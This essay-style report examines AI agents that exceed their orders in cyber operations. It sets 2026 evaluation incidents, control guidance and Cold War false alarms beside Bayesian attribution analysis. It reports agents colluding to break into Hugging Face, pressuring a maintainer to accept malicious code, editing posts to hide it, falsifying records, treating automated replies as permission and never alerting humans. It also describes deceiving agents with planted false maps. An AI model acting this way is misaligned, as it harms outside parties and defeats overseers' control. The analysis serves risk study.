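The adversary can also mislead the agent. Defenders have long used decoy computers to attract intruders, and they could also plant false information for an AI agent to read, such as a network map that labels another country's power company as a military depot. The agent would then attack the wrong target while trying to follow its orders.

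### Malfunctions, over-broad orders and misaligned goals

The intrusion into the radar network could have three explanations, each with its own remedy. If the agent misread an address and would otherwise have stayed within its limits, it malfunctioned, and engineers need to repair the fault. If the commander asked for a map of everything connected to the supply network, which included the radar, the order was too broad and needs to be narrowed. If the agent had been told that the radar was off limits and entered anyway to finish its map, its pursuit of the goal was misaligned, and a clearer order may not prevent that. Under the removal test, misalignment is not one of the routes when the order was too broad, because a perfectly obedient agent would also have entered the radar network.

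Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research likewise distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to occur occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. They therefore advise limiting where an AI system is deployed, which resources it can reach and what it may do with them. They list the military among the high-stakes settings.

An agent's account of why it crossed a limit is weak evidence. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that a fluent explanation cannot replace tool logs, network records and testimony from the people affected.

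### Stuxnet and the Patriot shootdowns

The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, also infected many unrelated computers. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60% of them in Iran. To reach the isolated plant, the worm copied itself through local networks and USB sticks until someone carried it inside. Its designers limited sabotage to systems with particular industrial controllers and motor drives, but they set much broader conditions for copying. The spread was therefore a result of the design, though American officials reportedly also blamed a programming error in a later version.

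During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. A British inquiry into the Tornado case found that the criteria for recognizing anti-radar missiles were too broad, and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had no wider picture of the airspace because the battery lacked its full communications equipment.

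Several of the causes listed above contributed to these accidents, including poorly drawn boundaries, connected networks and lost communication. But neither system was an agent with goals. Stuxnet copied itself whenever certain conditions held, and Patriot matched radar tracks to categories. Neither could work out that crossing a limit would help it succeed, so engineers could prevent a repeat by correcting the rules. An agent that pursues a goal may look for a way around the corrected rules.

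### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. But the benchmark's creators estimate that agents can't break into 30 to 40% of the programs through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found that they could exchange messages through a software server they all used.

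*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off for the test.

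The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate their flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI used no such check. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents.

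The instructions were narrow, and agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so this was neither a simple malfunction nor an over-broad order. One agent declined to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. These were small trials, and where the agents gave a reason, they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

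Two things make the evidence less certain. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. Most of the agents stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

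### Other tests in 2026

AISI had its own incident later that month, when it tested seven models on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

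AISI reports that in the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network.

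Unclear limits partly explain this behavior. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people, and a faulty prompt led some of them to believe that their task had no permitted solution. But others behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

AISI later tested the effect of clearer orders in a simulation that touched no live systems, again with cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so unclear orders can't explain all of them. Astra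 often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI considers the main limitation of the results to be that the model may have behaved differently because it saw signs of a simulation.

Anthropic's incident was mostly the fault of people. In July, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during its cyber evaluations. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, though the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If a model believed this, it thought it was allowed to attack its targets. A military agent with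 an outdated target list could make the same kind of error without being misaligned.

These cases are among 44 incidents METR has documented in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The count can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many runs went well.

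### What carries over to military use

All of these incidents occurred in tests run by companies or evaluators. The agents were trying to pass a test, and several had been given impossible tasks. None is known to have attacked anyone out of hostility or a wish for power. A military could choose targets more carefully, train its agents to show restraint and withdraw any that exceed their orders in exercises. The 29.2% figure comes from one simulation and doesn't predict how often a military agent would exceed its scope.

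However, the disabled safeguards make the tests more relevant to states than to ordinary customers. A classifier that blocks hacking would make an offensive agent useless, so a cyber command would have to remove it too. A state's agents would also face hard tasks. Some would be impossible because the rival has no exploitable flaw, and the agents might have no way to find this out. If a command ran hundreds of agents at once, they might share methods as OpenAI's agents did.

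Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. In the civilian cases, the victims could complain in public, a maintainer could refuse the code, and outside investigators could read the transcripts. Even so, TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government health portal, and that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A rival state that finds an intruder in its network has little reason to tell the state that sent it. Classification also means that fewer people can read the agent's logs, and officers who exceeded their own authority may not want anyone to read them.

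Responsibility is also harder to trace when a few people run many agents. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. They argue that identity, authorship and accountability become much harder to establish at this scale. An officer running 90 cyber agents might not know which of them had entered the radar network, or why.

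The consequences also depend on the target. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and repaired its systems, but a rival state might treat the same intrusion as an attack. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. One wargame can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests that a government might loosen its control over an agent just when exceeding orders would be most dangerous.

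### Whether ordinary security measures are enough

Many security experts think that familiar measures can contain such agents. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects several of their arguments. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need specialized machines found almost only in data centres. Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this makes the agents less capable and slower. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dismisses a warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, because it includes no account of how the swarm would persist or escape the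 police.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also maintains that the necessary tools and standards already exist. The NCSC said this in December 2026 in response to AISI's hardest test yet, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and that the successor typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The models' safeguards were off, and the network had automated protection but nobody to respond to an intrusion. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test shows that an operator can't rely on a hardened boundary alone to keep an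 agent within its scope, but given these conditions it doesn't show that the models could evade a capable security team.

The experts' case is strongest against the scenario in which an agent takes over the internet on its own. The naval standoff requires only one intrusion, by an agent that a state protects from the police and supplies with computing power. The command could still prevent the intrusion with ordinary measures, by restricting the agent's permissions and watching it closely. But these measures slow operations, as Hartman concedes, and a command that fears its rival is about to act will be reluctant to accept the delay.

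The US government has turned many of the measures into guidance. On 16 October 2026, the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or to ensure human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The practices also cover near misses.

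Operators should give agents as little access as the task requires, restrict them to an approved list of network addresses, and expect them to find any gap in these restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should approve the risk before a test starts or resumes, and that operators should check the monitors and shutdown mechanisms before restarting an agent. Following these practices strictly would probably have prevented much of what happened in July, because both the Hugging Face intrusion and AISI's incident depended on broader network access than the tasks required.

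These practices fit an offensive military agent less well. Inside a rival's network, the agent is beyond any gateway its operators control, and a list of approved addresses is of limited use when the agent's job is to find new ones. The definition of a control incident also excludes actions directed by an adversary, including those caused by instructions hidden in text the agent reads, so it would not cover a rival using such instructions to steer an agent towards a hospital. A commander has to prevent both kinds of error, even though separating them makes sense for investigators studying causes. The final practices, which ask operators to share details with the government and, where appropriate, the public, conflict directly with military secrecy.

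Separate guidance does address defence. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised users of AI agents in defence and critical infrastructure to deploy them gradually, monitor them rigorously and keep humans in oversight. The cyber command in the naval standoff abandoned gradual deployment when it gave up its last four months of testing, and voluntary guidance would not have stopped it.

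## Cold War false alarms during political crises

In the naval standoff scenario, an intrusion led to a war, though in a quiet year it would have led to a diplomatic protest. Nobody knows how a real government would react to such an intrusion, but nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms since about 1960, a few during crises and most in calmer times. These alarms are the best-documented evidence on whether a technical fault is more dangerous in a crisis. But there are few serious cases, and historians know the Soviet ones mainly from memoirs and interviews.

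### How a false alarm could reach the president

In the United States, satellites watched for the heat of missile launches and radars tracked missiles in flight. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes three steps by which the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) assessed alarms. A reading from one sensor led to a missile display conference, at which operators looked for an error. If a second kind of sensor confirmed the reading, NORAD called a threat assessment conference. If it had high confidence that the attack was real, it called a missile attack conference, which brought in the president. *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* (Phillips) counts 3,703 routine conferences, five threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences from January 1979 to June 1980.

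A crisis made it easier for a false alarm to pass these steps. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a false warning from one faulty sensor could be enough. Barrett and colleagues add that officers would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, which suggests they might have read an AI agent's intrusion into a radar network the same way.

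The president might also find it harder to hold back. Blair (2014) cites General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, who thought that withholding an attack in a crisis would take far more will than authorizing one.

### Faults in tense periods

Late on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war had begun because commanders had told them there would be no drills during the crisis. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

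On 28 October, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba that would strike near Tampa, Florida, within minutes. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the two together for a real launch. NORAD had no time to act before the predicted impact, and no explosion followed. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed both incidents from military records and interviews in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), so the basic events are fairly well established.

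The day before the radar alarm, US destroyers had dropped practice depth charges to signal the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the message apparently never reached the crew, who were too deep to receive radio. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, a senior officer named Vasily Arkhipov persuaded the captain to surface instead. Other recollections differ on how close the captain came to firing, and no document from the time settles the question.

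On 26 September 1983, weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported several missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found no technical fault, but the visual picture showed no launch, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that an attack without warning was unlikely, that a real one would involve more missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the incident.

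Chatham House considers that this alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. Podvig thinks the danger is somewhat exaggerated. He argues that Soviet leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which connected the launch system without launching any missiles. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's case is stronger because he follows the procedure step by step, though it too depends on memoirs and interviews.

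### Faults in calmer periods

On 9 November 1979, data from a training tape appeared on NORAD's live screens as a massive Soviet attack. US bomber and missile forces went on alert, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, according to the Arms Control Association. Officers then checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles.

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, as Borning recounts in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*. The number shown kept changing and differed between command posts. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that many officers took this alarm less seriously than the one the previous November. They rechecked the raw data and found no sign of missiles. Investigators later traced the numbers to a single failed computer chip.

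The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best-documented cases. Hart and Goldwater reported on them to a Senate committee within months in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), and the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) presents declassified records. Even so, accounts conflict. The Arms Control Association describes a call at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980 that told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, of 2,200 incoming missiles. He later said he had been a minute from recommending retaliation to the president when he learned the alarm was false. The article attributes the alarm to training software, which was the cause in 1979, but the hour and the unusual number of missiles fit the chip failure of 1980.

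The Soviet Union had a similar training error. In January 1978, a radar commander ran the system in training mode to show a party official how it worked, but did not tell his superiors. Podvig reports that an alarm of a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, and that officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. Nobody activated the launch procedure.

In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but its notice probably never reached the radar operators. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes that Russia never released official details of the incident. President Boris Yeltsin claimed the day after the launch that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" during the incident. Podvig doubts this claim because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence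 suggests that aides demonstrated the device to Yeltsin a day later. Postol later told the Institute for Public Accuracy that the alarm had come at a politically calm time, and that the same mistake in a tense one would carry a very serious risk of nuclear war.

In the calmer cases, officers had reason to doubt the alarm and usually had some way to check it. The pilots at Volk Field and the captain of B-59 had reason to believe war had started, and the captain had no way to check. Petrov's case falls in between, because relations were bad but there was no standoff that might explain a sudden attack.

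The comparison has weaknesses. 1979 and 1980 were only relatively calm times, since the 1979 alarm came five days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and the 1980 alarm came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Historians have also searched the records of October 1962 far more thoroughly than those of an ordinary month, so minor faults from that time are more likely to have become famous.

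### Able Archer 83

In early November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. No sensor failed during the exercise, but historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack.

Those who think they did rely partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain and reported alarm in Moscow. In 1990, a US presidential advisory board reviewed intelligence reports, including some about Soviet aircraft on alert in East Germany and Poland, and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The board credited an American general, Leonard Perroots, with a lucky decision not to raise the alert level of US forces in response.

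Simon Miles rejects this view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using archives from the former Eastern bloc, he argues that Warsaw Pact intelligence services had watched the exercise in earlier years and recognized it as a drill. A CIA-led estimate in 1984 had also concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war.

Both sides can accept that some Soviet units raised their readiness, because a commander might do that as a precaution even if no one in the Kremlin expected an attack. The Soviet leadership's records might settle the dispute, but they remain largely closed. Able Archer is therefore weak evidence that war was close. It does suggest that timing mattered, because Petrov would have had less reason to dismiss the alarm if the satellites had malfunctioned six weeks later, during the exercise.

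### Normal accidents and safety measures that backfire

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why better engineering might never eliminate such faults. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident from a combination of small failures. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design. Podvig thinks nuclear command and control appears to have both properties.

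Sagan used the history of the US nuclear arsenal to test this theory against a rival one. The rival theory holds that an organization can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if it makes safety a priority, trains constantly and builds in backups. Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that some safety measures, such as the sabotage alarm at Volk Field, had created new dangers.

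Another of his cases is a B-52 bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs. Its mission was to watch the warning radar at Thule so that commanders could tell a radar breakdown from an attack. If the plane had hit the radar, or one of its bombs had exploded nearby, the accident would have looked much like an attack. In 1980, another safeguard did cause a false alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles to show that its lines were working, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits.

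A crisis is likely to make a warning system more complex and more tightly coupled. The New Jersey radar was watching Cuba as part of a network improvised for the crisis. The two sides' forces also react to each other. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a loop in which one side responds to a false alarm by raising its readiness, and the other side sees this and does the same, which seems to confirm the original alarm.

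### Models of inadvertent war

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's records to estimate how often a false alarm might trigger an attack by a state that launches on warning, before any missile has landed. They concluded that an alarm severe enough to do so would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

Much depends on whether officers can explain an alarm before leaders have to decide. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed follows an exponential distribution. If the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes, the probability that the alarm is still unexplained is

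p = e^(−w/y)

If false alarms last 3.5 minutes on average, about 0.3% of them last longer than 20 minutes. US leaders would have roughly 20 minutes to decide whether to launch on warning of an attack by land-based missiles. They might have 3.25 minutes if the missiles came from submarines near the coast, and 40% of false alarms would last longer than that.

Linn Sennott also studied whether two false alarms could overlap and seem to confirm each other. If λ alarms a year occur at random and each lasts a fraction τ of a year, about λ²τ a year will begin while another is in progress. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year to evaluate possible threats. At 3.5 minutes each, the lowest rate gives one overlap in about 80 years and the highest gives one in just over two years. Most overlaps would be harmless, because two alarms would seem to confirm each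 other only if they came from different sensors and suggested the same attack. But a common cause, such as a test tape that feeds several displays, could make convincing overlaps more frequent than this calculation implies.

Barrett and colleagues combine such elements in a fault tree for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They give each uncertain quantity a range of values and run the model 10,000 times. The annual probability of war has a mean of 2% and a median of 0.9%, and 90% of results fall between 0.02% and 7%. If they assume that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and 90% of results fall between 0.001% and 5%.

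About half the risk in the main version therefore comes from crises. In the model, crises have an average probability of 2.7% a year and last 13 to 30 days, so the two countries are in crisis only about 0.16% of the time. The implied risk per day is several hundred times higher during a crisis than outside one.

This ratio reflects assumptions more than evidence. No leader is known to have faced a serious false alarm in a crisis, so the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the article treats every probability of launch from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm times it uses one case, the 1995 rocket, in which Yeltsin supposedly considered a launch and decided against it, which lowers the average to one third. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never faced that decision, the same method would give an average of one half for calm times too, although his account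 makes a launch look less likely.

The model also treats the Russian system as equivalent to the American one, with leaders who might launch on warning. Podvig disputes this for the Soviet period, so the model may overstate the Soviet share of the risk. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the model leaves out many possible failures.

### An invented example

A simpler calculation shows why rare crises can account for most of the total risk of a launch. Suppose a country is in crisis 2% of the time and has serious false alarms at a rate of 0.5 a year, in calm times and crises alike. Suppose also that the chance of an alarm leading to a launch is 1 in 10,000 in calm times and 1 in 50 in a crisis.

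| Period | Serious alarms a year | Chance of launch per alarm | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (98% of the time) | 0.49 | 0.01% | 0.0049% |
| Crisis (2% of the time) | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0200% |
| Total | 0.50 | | 0.0249% |

The annual risk is about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. About 80% of it comes from the 2% of the time spent in crisis, and without crises the annual risk would be 0.005%. The interaction contrast for a single alarm is almost 2 percentage points, because a crisis can't cause this kind of war without a false alarm.

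The 80% share depends on the assumption that an alarm is 200 times more dangerous in a crisis. If it were only 20 times more dangerous, crises would account for 29% of a much smaller total risk. If the factor were 200 and crises also doubled the rate of alarms, as hurried deployments and higher alert levels might, the share would rise from 80% to 89%.

### Robust safeguards or luck

False alarms have never started a nuclear war, and sceptics take this as evidence that the safeguards work. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* concludes that none of the false alarms it discusses posed a large danger of accidental war. According to the National Security Archive, the US defence secretary told President Carter after the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to expect another, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. Podvig describes a malfunction in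 the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, which all but one recognized as a mistake.

Lundgren (2018) is much more pessimistic, estimating in *What Are the Odds?* that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years was greater than 50%, or a little over 1% a year. This figure covers not only false alarms but also wars that grow out of an international crisis or a conventional war.

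Survival alone is not enough to decide between these views. The world had roughly an even chance of getting through the 66 years at Lundgren's rate and a 98% chance at the invented example's 0.025% a year, so survival favours the lower figure by only about two to one. In a similar check, Barrett and colleagues find that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 8%.

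The absence of nuclear war is also subject to a selection effect. Nobody would be alive to record a war that killed everyone, so anyone studying the record would find no such war, however high the risk had been. The effect is weaker for wars that leave survivors, as most nuclear wars probably would. It is still a good reason to rely less on the absence of war than on how far each alarm got and how many safeguards remained when someone stopped it.

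By this measure, the sceptics' case is strong for alarms in calm periods. Very few alarms reached even a threat assessment conference, and officers dismissed those that did by checking data available within minutes. Petrov's alarm would still have had to pass several other people. By contrast, on the more alarming account of B-59, a few exhausted officers were the last safeguard.

The record of false alarms in calm periods is little guide to how the same safeguards would perform in a crisis. In the invented example, about 20 serious alarms would occur in forty years, but on average fewer than one would occur during a crisis. A country could correctly dismiss all 20 and still not know whether its chance of a mistaken launch in a crisis was 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. The best evidence for an interaction between false alarms and crises is therefore NORAD's written and customary procedure, under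 which it would have accepted weaker proof of an attack in a crisis.

Procedures can also change. Podvig credits Soviet restraint largely to a strategy of retaliating only after nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed the country to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles have been launched against it. Podvig suspects that the new wording is partly meant to leave an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure remains the same.

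## AI incidents blamed on the wrong state

The officers who dismissed Cold War false alarms could usually check their own sensors. When an intruder enters a warning network or cuts off a city's power, officials also have to work out who did it, which is called attribution. A government could blame a state that had nothing to do with the incident, whereas the rival's officers in the naval standoff blamed the right state and misjudged only its purpose.

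### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the catalyst that sets off a chemical reaction without being changed by it. For example, a small state might secretly fire one missile at an American city and hope Washington would blame Moscow.

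Many considered the idea unworkable. The plotter needed a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it unseen, which few states had and terrorists were unlikely to get. A single explosion would not look much like a Soviet first strike, which would have hit many targets at once. Both superpowers also had submarines that could survive an attack, so their leaders could investigate before retaliating. If they traced the missile, the small state could expect to be destroyed.

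In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), the political scientist James Johnson argues that cyber and AI tools remove the first of these obstacles, because a plotter doesn't need a nuclear weapon if it can convince one nuclear power that another is about to strike. In a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson sketches several ways this could happen. A group could hack two rivals at once and make each attack appear to come from the other. It could flood social media with false satellite images of one side's mobile missile launchers on the move. Or a state could hire hackers to plant in a third country's intelligence system a fake video of enemy commanders planning a strike. Johnson expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about each other and to take less care in establishing who is responsible.

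Johnson's closest real case is a small one from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister believed the crude fabrication and reminded Israel on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and that denial was enough to end the matter. Johnson accepts that a back channel or better detection tools could also defuse his scenarios. He makes a good case that a catalytic attack has become easier to attempt. It is much less clear whether one would succeed, because nuclear powers with secure forces can still take time to investigate, unless they plan to launch on warning.

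### When the third party is a misaligned agent

Johnson's plotters want a war, or at least want to profit from one. A misaligned agent could start the same chain of events without either aim. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into the control network of a Chinese power grid to get more computing power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a similarly narrow purpose. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and blame the US government. American officials truthfully deny responsibility, but a guilty government would also deny it, and the officials may not even know that the agent exists.

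*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) lists catalytic escalation as one of several kinds of unintended escalation. Another is inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a line that it considers harmless but its rival considers important. A single episode can involve more than one kind. The company's agent would cause catalytic escalation. The cyber command's agent in the naval standoff is closer to the inadvertent kind, because it belonged to the state that the rival blamed. Evidence of who owned the agent might calm the dispute over the company's agent, but it would make the naval standoff worse unless the command could also show what it had ordered its agent to do.

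An AI agent that isn't trying to provoke a conflict is in some ways less dangerous than a plotter who is. Most of the agent's intrusions would happen in calm periods and many would leave an obvious trail, whereas a plotter would wait for a crisis and plant false clues. But the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an agent that doesn't know it is risking a war, and accidents could be much more frequent than plots. Agents may also hide their tracks for other reasons, as some did in the tests of July 2026.

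Under the removal test, a war between two states could combine misuse and conflict if a human plotter provokes it. It combines misalignment and conflict if a runaway AI agent provokes it and the states would not have fought without their existing hostility.

### The attribution calculation

Suppose investigators have narrowed the possible culprits to two, the rival state and a rogue agent that nobody directed. They can update their view with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

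odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the rival did it divided by the probability that the rogue agent did. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the rival did it divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent did. For example, if the intruder spent hours in networks of no military value, and this is three times as likely if the agent did it, the likelihood ratio is 1/3.

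In a crisis, officials might start with a 70% probability that the rival is responsible, or odds of 7 to 3. The evidence lowers the odds to 7 to 9, or a probability of 44%. In a quiet year, they might start at 20%, or 1 to 4, and the same evidence lowers this to 1 to 12, or 8%. Neither group has made a mistake. A higher starting probability can be sensible in a crisis because a rival has more reason to attack.

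Whether a government should then retaliate depends on how bad it considers each error. If it thinks leaving a real attack unanswered is twice as bad as retaliating against an innocent rival, it will retaliate whenever the probability that the rival is guilty is above one third. It therefore retaliates in the crisis, although the rival is more likely innocent than guilty, and holds back in the quiet year. If it considered the two errors equally bad, the threshold would be one half and it would hold back both times. Fear of a first strike makes waiting seem worse, so a crisis can both raise the starting probability and lower the threshold.

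Further evidence narrows the gap between the two cases. The table shows the probability that the rival was responsible after several independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if an agent acted.

| Pieces of evidence | Crisis | Quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% |
| One | 44% | 8% |
| Two | 21% | 3% |
| Three | 8% | 1% |

A government in a crisis needs three pieces of evidence to become as confident of its rival's innocence as a government in a quiet year is after one. With a retaliation threshold of one third, a second piece is enough to prevent retaliation if it arrives before leaders decide. The pieces must also be independent. Three agencies that rely on the same server log have only one piece of evidence.

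States could weaken this evidence by disguising their attacks as the work of runaway agents, an excuse that becomes more believable with every well-publicized agent incident. Suppose the aimless wandering appears in 60% of rogue-agent intrusions and 20% of state attacks, which gives the ratio of three. If states learned to imitate it in 40% of their attacks, the ratio would fall to 1.5. Observing the wandering in the crisis would then lower the probability of a state attack only from 70% to 61%.

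### The "Robot Insurgency" exercises

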